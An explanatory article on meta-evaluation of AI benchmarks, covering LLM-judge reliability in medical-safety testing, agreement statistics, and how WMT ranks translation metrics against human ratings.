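# Meta-evaluation: how to tell whether an AI evaluation can be trusted

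## What it means to evaluate an evaluation

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of an evaluation. In artificial intelligence, the evaluation is usually a test of a language model that produces a score, such as the share of exam questions the model got right or the share of its answers that were harmful. A meta-evaluation examines the test rather than the model. Researchers check whether the score stays the same when they repeat the test, whether an automated scorer agrees with subject experts, and whether tests with different names measure the same thing.

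*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that decisions to deploy AI systems, certify them as safe and declare them compliant with regulation all rest on benchmark scores. The methods for checking those scores are new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

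An item is one question or task. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring answers, and a metric is any rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. When there is no answer key, the scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. The evaluation pipeline is everything between a question about a model and the reported number: items, prompts, software, model answers, scorer and averaging.

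### Origin of the term

The term "meta-evaluation" comes from programme evaluation, the field that assesses schools, housing schemes and other public projects. Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, recalls inventing it for a report to the Urban Institute, a research organisation that had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and could not compare the results. Scriven's first article on the subject appeared in 1969. *The Metaevaluation Imperative* (Stufflebeam, 2001) paraphrases that article's definition as any evaluation of an evaluation, evaluation system or evaluation device. It also describes a case from 1995, when Stufflebeam and two colleagues examined how Teach for America graded its trainee teachers. They observed the assessors' training, read the portfolios and analysed how reliable the ratings were. Both writers warn against confusing meta-evaluation, which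 can concern a single study, with meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies of one question.

In machine translation, *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) used the term "meta-evaluation" for a comparison of eleven automatic metrics with human judgements, and also measured how consistent the human judges were. The term now has a quite specific meaning in that field. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) describes a procedure in which people and the automatic scorer each score the same set of translation systems, and the two rankings are checked for agreement. Meta-evaluation of AI systems in general has kept this comparison and added the wider audit that Scriven and Stufflebeam intended.

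### One score from item to claim

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot gives unsafe medical advice. It writes 500 patient questions, sends each to the chatbot, and has an LLM judge label every answer safe or unsafe according to a written rubric. The judge labels 50 answers unsafe, so the team reports that the chatbot gives unsafe advice 10% of the time. That rate is realistic. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on nerve pain from diabetes and classified 28 of 300 answers (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe.

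Two studies by the physician Koyar Afrasyab examine situations close to the team's. The prompt study, Afrasyab's *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), tested whether an instruction to be cautious stops four models from giving definite diagnoses or treatment plans when they have too little information. The deletion study, Afrasyab's *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), removed the second half of the last message in each of 50 health conversations and tested whether four models noticed the gap.

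An evaluation's items can make its results misleading. If most of the team's questions concern colds, a low rate of unsafe advice is little evidence that the chatbot handles overdoses safely. Items can also fail to pose the problem they should. In the deletion study, a program shortened the prompts. Afrasyab audited 33 of them and found that 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 still contained enough information for an answer, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative work, where caution about missing facts is the wrong standard. A chatbot may lose the point for confidently answering an answerable question, even though doing so is not unsafe.

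The prompt is the text around the item, including any standing instruction to the chatbot. In the prompt study, the same models, on the same cases and with the same judge, gave unsafe answers 49.3% of the time after a plain instruction and 24.7% after one that told them to list missing evidence and hold back when the evidence was insufficient. On a smaller set of cases, Afrasyab tried two rewordings of the cautious instruction, which lowered the rate by 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 for the original. The content of the instruction mattered much more than its exact wording. If the team tests its chatbot with an instruction that the public version lacks, the 10% is the rate for a version the public doesn't use.

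The software that carries items to the model and answers to the scorer can fail silently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a program that looked for a single capital letter as the model's multiple-choice answer, so it read the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence as option I. A second program left the answer options out of the question. Both bugs produced findings with a plausible explanation, and only someone who read the raw prompts and answers would have caught them. In *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026), a test system recorded every failed script as a success because of a mismatch between two of its parts. The medical team could make the same mistake by storing "safe" whenever the judge's reply does not arrive. Such errors last because the faulty part is the one that would have detected the fault, as *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*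 (2026) observes of scoring code.

The model's answer varies from run to run because language models normally choose their words partly at random. When Afrasyab generated answers to 40 cases five times over, the judge's label was the same all five times in 68% of the combinations of case, model and prompt. Answers can also be incomplete. In one physician review, 21 of 90 responses were cut off or otherwise impossible to judge, and these came disproportionately from the responses that both of the study's LLM judges had labelled unsafe. An answer that stops before its warning looks dangerous, but the cause may be a length limit that the testers set.

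The choice of scorer can change the result more than any of this. In the prompt study, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 applied the same rubric to 3,534 answers and agreed on 67% of them. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 did not, and the reverse happened for only 15. The cautious instruction reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 was. On a sample of 120 answers that physicians also labelled, GPT-5.4-nano called 44% unsafe, while the majority of physicians called 6.7% unsafe. This doesn't mean that LLM judges are generally too strict. In the deletion study, four judges credited the chatbots with appropriate caution on 66% to 84% of a 50-answer sample, while the stricter of two independent clinicians did so on 52%.

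The human ratings used to check an automated scorer can be faulty too. Afrasyab discarded one physician's ratings of a 90-answer set because this reviewer had marked 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another set, and had used nearly identical wording in 79 of the 90 explanations. The human ratings therefore need to be checked as well, and that check presumably needs its own. Scriven thought that budgets would end this regress. For example, a programme that costs $100,000 might get a $10,000 evaluation and a $1,000 meta-evaluation, and whoever reviews the meta-evaluation might be paid with a good dinner.

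Averaging discards information that a reader may want. Of the 28 unsafe answers about nerve pain, 10 had minor problems, 12 had moderate ones and 6 had major ones, but a plain percentage counts them all equally. Pooling results across models also hides differences between them. The cautious instruction reduced unsafe answers by 43.0 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 6.3 for Grok 4.3, so the average of 24.7 is far from both results.

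The last thing to check is the claim, where people most easily read more into the number than the evaluation supports. The team found that one judge, using one rubric, labelled 10% of the answers to 500 particular questions unsafe. "The chatbot gives unsafe advice 10% of the time" is a broader claim, about the advice patients receive. The prompt study shows how much a result and the claim based on it can differ. Its rubric counted a refusal to diagnose as safe, even when the case contained everything needed for a diagnosis. On 330 such complete cases, the cautious instruction cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 75% to 17%. Afrasyab treats these accuracy figures as provisional because they also came from a single LLM judge, but a fall of that size makes "safer" a doubtful summary of what the instruction did.

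*Measurement Without Validity* argues that such errors compound. In its example, a pipeline loses 30% of the valid signal in task writing, 20% in simulation and 25% in judging, which leaves 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the losses are independent. Real errors can overlap or even cancel, as when a harsh judge grades questions that were too easy. The calculation is best read as a reason to check every step, since good judging cannot make up for a bad set of questions.

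### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement stays when someone repeats it after changing conditions that should not affect the result. Validity is how well a score supports the interpretation or decision people use it for.

A pipeline can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the team reruns its judge on the 500 stored answers and it labels the same 50 unsafe. The judge is perfectly repeatable, but physicians then read the answers and find that it marks blunt wording as unsafe and passes anything that ends with advice to see a doctor, including several answers with a dangerous dose. The 10% figure is reliable but invalid as a rate of unsafe advice, and more reruns would not have exposed the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes the extreme case of a judge that always prefers whichever of two answers comes first,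 which would agree with itself perfectly. The paper also reports real judges that combine high repeatability with a strong bias of this kind.

Adding judges does not close the gap, because language models can make the same mistakes. In the deletion study, all four judges accepted 31 of the 50 sampled answers as suitably cautious, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74% of those 31. Each scorer may also have its own consistent errors, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) concluded after applying four automatic scorers to the same 2,160 episodes, each a record of an AI system working through a task.

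How reliable a score is depends on what the team varies. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that agreement between repeated runs applies only to the prompt and model that produced them. Reliability also depends on whether the score is for a single output (the item level) or is a model's average (the system level). Although a third of the individual labels in Afrasyab's repeated runs were unstable, the cautious instruction lowered the rate of unsafe answers by at least 25 points in every repeat, because the noise in single labels had largely averaged out. An average that jumped from 4% to 16% between runs would invalidate the team's claim, because no interpretation of either number would be reliable.

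Whether an evaluation is valid depends on how its scores are used. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommendations for documenting LLM judges, draws on measurement theory to stress that reliability and validity concern the interpretation of scores in a context, and are not fixed properties of a test. In the prompt study, for example, the physicians' majority judged 6 of 66 sampled answers unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano, acting as the judge, flagged all 6, but also flagged about 27 of the 60 safe ones. This may be acceptable for a hospital that wants a first filter before human review, if six cases are enough to go on, but a team that used the same labels to publish a rate of unsafe answers would badly overstate it.

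Evidence about validity also includes convergent validity, which means that measures of the same concept correlate strongly, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different concepts correlate less strongly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) trace both terms to work by Campbell and Fiske in 1959.

### Measuring correlation, agreement and error

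Suppose the team tests five chatbots and has both physicians and the judge estimate each one's rate of unsafe advice. Pearson correlation measures how close the five pairs of estimates lie to a straight line. It ranges from -1, where one set of estimates falls steadily as the other rises, through 0, to +1, where both rise together. Shayegh and Kazemi note that it is sensitive to outliers. One chatbot with a much higher rate of unsafe advice than the rest can produce a high correlation even when the judge's estimates for the other four don't track the physicians'.

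Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall correlation is the share of chatbot pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the judge and the physicians disagree only about which chatbot is best and which is second, they order nine of the ten pairs alike, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Spearman's is 0.9. A constant error lowers neither these rank correlations nor Pearson's, so a judge whose unsafe rate is 20 points above the physicians' for every chatbot still scores +1 on all three.

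For labels such as safe and unsafe, the simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. It flatters them when one label is common. Let the judge and a physician each label 100 of the team's answers:

| | Physician: safe | Physician: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers. But each calls 90% of the answers safe, and two raters who did that without reading anything would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

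$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.11$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge in this table gets the overall rate right, at 10%, but finds only 2 of the 10 answers that the physician considers unsafe.

Statisticians disagree about how to define chance agreement when labels are this lopsided. Afrasyab reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa because a common label lowers kappa. AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement and gives 0.80 for the same table. Either coefficient alone is misleading, so the table's four counts are worth printing. Lopsided labels are common in medical safety. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology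 patients, 95.3% of 6,291 answers received the top mark for safety in LLM-based ratings. Two raters who each gave the top mark that often would agree on about 91% of answers by chance, whether or not the answers deserved it.

Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to any number of raters and to ordered or numerical scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

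The standard error of the average is how far the result would typically move if the team drew a new set of questions of the same kind. For a rate of 10% on 500 independent questions, it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, and an interval of about two standard errors either side runs from 7.4% to 12.6%. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) reports that 77.2% of the evaluation harnesses it studied (the software that runs such tests) had no way to quantify uncertainty.

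The formula accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for variation from the choice of judge or the wording of prompts, which adding more questions does not reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) splits the variation in scores into variance components, the shares that come from items, prompts, judges and other sources, and finds that ordinary standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. If the medical team's standard error were too small by the same proportion, the correct figure would be between 2.9 and 4.5 points. At 4.5 points, the interval would run from about 1% to 19%.

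### Kinds of evidence

The oldest way to test a pipeline is to compare its scores with human ratings. Machine translation researchers have done this for two decades, and others now check LLM judges the same way, which raises the question of whose ratings should count as the standard. If physicians have labeled some of the answers, the team can use those labels to statistically correct the judge's rate on the rest. The team can repeat runs to measure how much of a score is chance, and change prompts, judges and software to see where the score shifts. In a known-answer test, the team gives the pipeline a case whose correct score it has fixed in advance, such as an answer that recommends a lethal dose. Correlation between benchmarks, first for capabilities and then for safety, helps show whether tests with different names measure different things and whether tests with the same name measure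 the same thing. Experts can inspect the items and the grading line by line. The team can also compare its scores with results in use, which for a medical chatbot means what happens to the patients who follow its advice.

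## Machine translation: two decades of comparing metrics with human ratings

Machine translation researchers have compared automatic metrics with human ratings at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) for about two decades, including a 2007 comparison of eleven metrics by Callison-Burch and colleagues. The organisers have changed how they rank metrics several times since then, usually after somebody showed that the existing method rewarded metrics for the wrong thing. The same mistakes are possible when evaluating any automated scorer, including an LLM judge.

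### How the yearly task works

The task starts with multiple translation systems translating the same source texts. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 16 language pairs and around 20 systems for each.

People then score the translations. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) lists three scoring methods that WMT used between 2015 and 2024. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters give each translation a number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error, and the score is the sum of the penalties, generally 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In error span annotation (ESA), expert raters mark the errors and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. Which translations count as good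 depends partly on whether experts or crowd workers rate them.

Metric developers receive the source texts and the translations, usually with a reference, a trusted translation of the same text. They submit a score for every translation. Some metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Others, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human scores from earlier years. LLM judges are now a third group. The organisers then calculate how well each metric agrees with the human scores. The formula for this is called a meta-metric, and it determines which metric wins.

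WMT compares metrics with human ratings at both the system level and the item level, which translation researchers call the segment level. System-level results show whether a metric can pick the better of two systems. A company that wants to send only its worst translations to a human editor needs a metric that works at the item level, and good system-level results don't guarantee that.

### How one bad system inflates a correlation

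The traditional system-level meta-metric was Pearson correlation. Suppose that people give four good systems average scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 73, 71, 74 and 70. The correlation is -0.42, so the metric tends to score the better systems lower. If we add a bad system that gets 40 from people and 30 from the metric, the correlation rises to 0.99.

The metric is no better at comparing the good systems than before, but a straight line from the bad system to the cluster of good ones passes near all five points because the differences within the cluster are tiny compared with the 40-point gap. Shayegh and Kazemi credit the 2020 paper *Tangled up in BLEU*, by Mathur and colleagues, with showing how sensitive WMT's correlations were to such outliers. Almost any metric can detect a broken system, but developers mostly need help choosing between two good ones.

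### Comparing systems in pairs

In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues proposed pairwise accuracy, which is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do, leaving out pairs that people scored equally. In the example, the metric orders two of the six pairs of good systems correctly. The bad system adds four easy pairs, which raises the accuracy from 33% to 60%. An outlier still helps, but 60% rightly looks mediocre, since guessing would get about 50%.

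WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023, but this measure ignores how certain each comparison is. If two systems are almost equally good, a different sample of texts could reverse their order, yet the metric gets full credit or none depending on whether it ranks them in the same order as the human ratings.

Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares degrees of confidence. For each pair of systems, a program repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random, text by text, and counts how often the reshuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. That share is a p-value. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 favours the second, and 0.5 is a toss-up. The program does this once with the human scores and once with the metric's, and the meta-metric is an average over all pairs:

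$$\text{SPA} = \text{average of } \left(1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|\right)$$

If the p-value is 0.48 for the human ratings and 0.52 for the metric, they rank the two systems in opposite orders, so ordinary pairwise accuracy gives the metric 0. Soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.96, because neither p-value shows a clear difference between the systems. If the p-values are 0.01 and 0.45, the rankings agree, but soft pairwise accuracy gives the metric only 0.56 because the human ratings show a clear difference and the metric doesn't.

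When Lavie and colleagues scored the 2025 metrics both ways, no metric's result changed by more than 0.033. The soft version separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for the ordinary version, but the top metrics were much the same.

Besides measuring how well metrics agree with human ratings, researchers can rank them by how much human rating work each one saves, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) do in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*.

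### Comparing single translations

The simplest item-level method pools all translations of all texts and calculates one correlation between metric and human scores. But translations of harder texts tend to score lower, so a metric that measured only text difficulty would correlate well with human scores without distinguishing good translations from bad ones. WMT therefore compares translations of the same text with each other.

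Ties are another difficulty. People often give two translations the same score, for instance because neither contains an error, while many metrics produce long decimals that almost never match. In 2023, Deutsch and colleagues proposed giving a metric credit for predicting a tie, and treating its scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold. Suppose people give three translations penalties of 0, 0 and 5, and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.62. Without a threshold, the metric wrongly ranks the first translation above the second. A threshold of 0.05 makes those two a tie, so the metric gets all three pairs right.

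Accuracy with ties still counts every pair equally, so misjudging two translations that differ by a comma lowers a metric's score as much as preferring nonsense to a correct translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) to solve this. For every pair of translations of the same text, PDP takes the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric's scores. It then calculates a single Pearson correlation over the differences from all texts. Misjudging a 1-point gap has little effect on a metric's PDP if the metric gets the 20-point gaps right.

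Pooling the differences also avoids a problem with calculating a correlation for each text separately. If every translation of a text is perfect except one with a trivial slip, that translation's score is an extreme outlier within the text. When the differences from hundreds of texts are pooled, the ones caused by the slip are small compared with the rest.

Because PDP is a Pearson correlation, it is still sensitive to outliers. When Dilanni and Deutsch added several kinds of artificial error to human scores, random noise affected PDP less than it affected accuracy with ties, but a single extreme value affected PDP more. They consider this acceptable because researchers can find extreme values by inspection and limit them. Limiting them works for data errors, but some extreme scores are correct. In 2025, several systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, and raters gave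 many of those translations less than 10 out of 100. A metric that was good at detecting these failures might score well on PDP even if it could not rank the acceptable translations.

### Sentinel metrics

Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so it is hard to show that one meta-metric is better than another. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues partly addressed this problem with sentinel metrics, which deliberately lack information that a competent metric needs. One sentinel receives only the source text, another only the reference, and a third only the translation. The source-only and reference-only sentinels give every translation of a text the same score, so they cannot tell good translations from bad. Sentinels provide a known-answer test for meta-metrics because they should rank low. If one ranks high, the meta-evaluation is probably flawed.

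Dilanni and Deutsch ranked 26 metrics on English-to-German translations from 2024 with four item-level meta-metrics. The sentinels came out as follows:

| Meta-metric | Translation-only sentinel | Source-only sentinel | Reference-only sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all texts pooled | 10th | 13th | 15th |
| Pearson, text by text | 11th | joint last | joint last |
| Accuracy with ties | 6th | joint last | joint last |
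| PDP | 16th | joint last | joint last |

Pooled Pearson correlation fails the test badly, ranking a metric that is given only the source text above BLEU, chrF and several others. Accuracy with ties ranks this source-only sentinel last, but only narrowly. The sentinel ties every pair, so it gets credit for the pairs that people also tied. That gave it 0.429 on this data, compared with 0.431 for BLEU.

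The translation-only sentinel's sixth place needs a different explanation. Dilanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics that each reported one category of human-marked error perfectly. Under accuracy with ties, these metrics' results correlated more strongly with the number of errors in the category (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with the average weight of those errors (0.30). Under PDP, the correlation was stronger for average weight (0.74) than for the number of errors (0.40). A sentinel that detects many minor style errors would therefore do well under accuracy with ties.

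PDP also handled human ratings better than accuracy with ties did. When a second and third round of human ratings for English-to-German translations from 2023 were evaluated as if they were metrics, PDP ranked them first and second, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth.

These results favour PDP, but no one knows exactly where the translation-only sentinel should rank. Bad translations are often awkward to read, so a metric can learn something about quality from the translation alone. The sentinel should rank below good metrics that also have the source text, but that could mean 16th place or 20th.

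### How the choice of systems favours adequacy or fluency

The result of a meta-evaluation also depends on which translation systems it includes. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits the MQM errors in five WMT datasets into errors of adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source) and fluency (how grammatical and natural it is). In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. A metric that gives each system a single score can agree with only one of the two rankings for such a pair.

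The overall human score is roughly the sum of the two penalties, so it mostly follows whichever penalty varies more between systems. Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Their totals are 2.2, 4.1 and 6.0. Judged against these totals, a perfect measure of adequacy would order every pair of systems correctly, while a perfect measure of fluency would get every pair wrong.

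The WMT data had a milder form of this imbalance. The variance between systems averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. The overall human ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of system pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%, so metrics that lean towards adequacy have an advantage.

Part of this could be intentional, because raters may consider errors of meaning more serious. Shayegh and colleagues wanted to keep that preference and isolate the effect of which systems took part, so they divided the variation between systems by the variation among each system's own translations. Heavier penalties increase both and cancel out in the ratio. It still averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the systems differed more in adequacy.

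They then built artificial systems to change the balance. When the systems were built to differ in adequacy, the overall human ranking matched the adequacy ranking on 94% of pairs and the fluency ranking on 53%. When they were built to differ in fluency, it matched the adequacy ranking on 62% and the fluency ranking on 82%. The scoring rules were the same in both cases, so the choice of systems alone can change which quality a meta-evaluation rewards.

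Shayegh and Kazemi criticise the idea of removing this imbalance as if it were a bias. Nobody knows how adequacy and fluency vary across all the translation systems in the world, so there is no neutral balance to restore. They also argue that the artificial systems were unrepresentative. Their alternative keeps the real systems but gives them unequal weights. The user chooses a target for

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of adequacy}}{\text{variance of adequacy} + \text{variance of fluency}}$$

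and an algorithm finds the weights that reach it while staying as close to equal as possible. The variances in the 2025 paper put β between about 0.69 and 0.88 in the five datasets, which is a wide range for a quantity that nobody chose. Reweighting has limits, since it cannot produce a test of fluency from systems that hardly differ in fluency. Users also still have to decide which balance suits their purpose.

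The set of systems can distort results in another way, because some developers train their systems to score well on particular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only the 2025 systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, the soft pairwise accuracy of COMET22, a 2022 version of COMET, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, which they used as an LLM judge, barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. The researchers warn developers not to evaluate a system with a metric that played any part in its training.

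### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 task compared 48 metrics, including 12 general-purpose LLM judges. GPT-4.1 had the highest score for comparing systems. The three best metrics for comparing single translations were YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare the meaning of words in the translation and the reference, while chrF, which dates from 2015, only compares character sequences. Claude 4 was in the second-best group for comparing systems but in the 31st group for comparing single translations.

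The organisers called the item-level result surprising and pointed out that the texts were fewer, longer and deliberately difficult, and that the task covered more languages than before. The meta-metric may also have contributed. The organisers report that the sentinels ranked low throughout, but at the item level the translation-only sentinel scored 0.494, ahead of all 12 LLM judges. The item-level meta-metric was accuracy with ties, which also ranked this kind of sentinel sixth on the 2024 data. Shayegh and colleagues avoided item-level comparisons because they considered the handling of ties unresolved. The 2025 ranking is therefore weak evidence that chrF evaluates single translations better than an LLM does.

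Other findings from 2025 don't depend on that ranking. In language pairs where raters judged the reference mediocre, YiSi-1's system-level score was 0.163 lower than in pairs with excellent references. Several LLM judges that worked without a reference did better in the pairs with mediocre references. This pattern is what one would expect, but the two groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole difference.

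Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those a human rater scored below 10. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the catastrophes and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and chrF 17%. For Egyptian Arabic, the second rater reached 98% and Claude 4 reached 77%, but the source-only sentinel reached 76%, presumably by flagging nearly everything.

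The study also shows that statistical significance on a metric alone can be misleading. A difference of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU. The difference has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference.

The 2026 task covered 21 language pairs and changed both the references and the human scoring (WMT, 2026). The references were edited machine translations or synthetic texts, whereas translators had written earlier ones from scratch. The human scores came from contrastive ESA, a new version of ESA in which raters evaluate several translations of a text together. Participants did not know how these scores would differ from the old ones. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an LLM judge entered in a new subtask, which was to decide whether a translation was free of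 errors. Garland and Berger chose a version that performed almost equally well over a range of cut-off scores, even if another version did better at its best cut-off on older data.

The organisers also switched from accuracy with ties to PDP. The 2025 scores below cover the 14 language pairs with reference translations, while the 2026 scores cover eight priority pairs. The 2026 scores come from *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the Chinese company Tencent reports on translation models and reproduces part of the official results.

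| Metric | 2025, system level (SPA) | 2025, item level (accuracy with ties) | 2026, system level (SPA) | 2026, item level (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |

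In 2026, a strong LLM judge was clearly ahead of chrF at the item level, but only 0.034 ahead at the system level. The change of meta-metric may explain part of the reversal, but the human scores, references, languages and models changed too. WMT publishes its data, so somebody could check this by applying PDP to the 2025 scores.

In Zheng and colleagues' table, an LLM judge based on the older model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 across the two levels, below the conventional metric chrF at 0.746. This contradicts their claim that all the LLM-based scorers clearly beat conventional metrics. Their own scorer, TransRubric, tops the table with 0.832. An official entry that used the same Gemini model scored 0.830, and a lead of 0.002 means very little without a significance test.

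Zheng and colleagues also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. The researchers conclude that TransRubric is far more consistent than people, but ten annotators can differ because they have different standards, whereas the ten runs all used the same two models and rubric. A fairer test would have one person score the translations ten times. The researchers' comparison of preferences is more informative. TransRubric picked the same translation as the expert-revised scores in 59.9% of pairs, and the annotators did so in 54.7% on average, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. With agreement that low among professionals, a single person's rating is an unreliable standard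 for judging a metric.

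## Checking LLM judges against human labels

WMT collects new human ratings every year and tests translation metrics against them. Researchers who use LLM judges to grade chatbots have mostly relied on a few fixed sets of human labels, and the most widely used set dates from 2023.

### MT-Bench and the 85% result

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for people when comparing chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed.

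With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. An LLM judge seemed as good as another person and far cheaper. In the same month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added GPT-4's MT-Bench grades to a public ranking of chatbots. Two years later, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Progress Illusion* that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation (training models on choices between answers) relied solely on AlpacaEval, another test that uses an LLM judge.

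The 85% figure excludes ties, which leaves out many of the difficult cases. For the first question in each conversation, 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a human had no ties. Over all 1,343, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% for random guessing. This implies that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only about a third of the other 484 comparisons.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers also showed them its verdict. People called 75% of these verdicts reasonable and were willing to change their own choice in 34% of cases. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation.

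### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the largest check of LLM judges so far, with 21 judges from nine developers, 118 runs and about 541,000 judgements. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, along with two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, labelled for objective correctness, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows six of the judges. Its figures for repeatability and position bias come from MT-Bench, and repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

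| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
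| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 0.889 | 0.013 |

Eleven of the 21 judges changed rank by four or more places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

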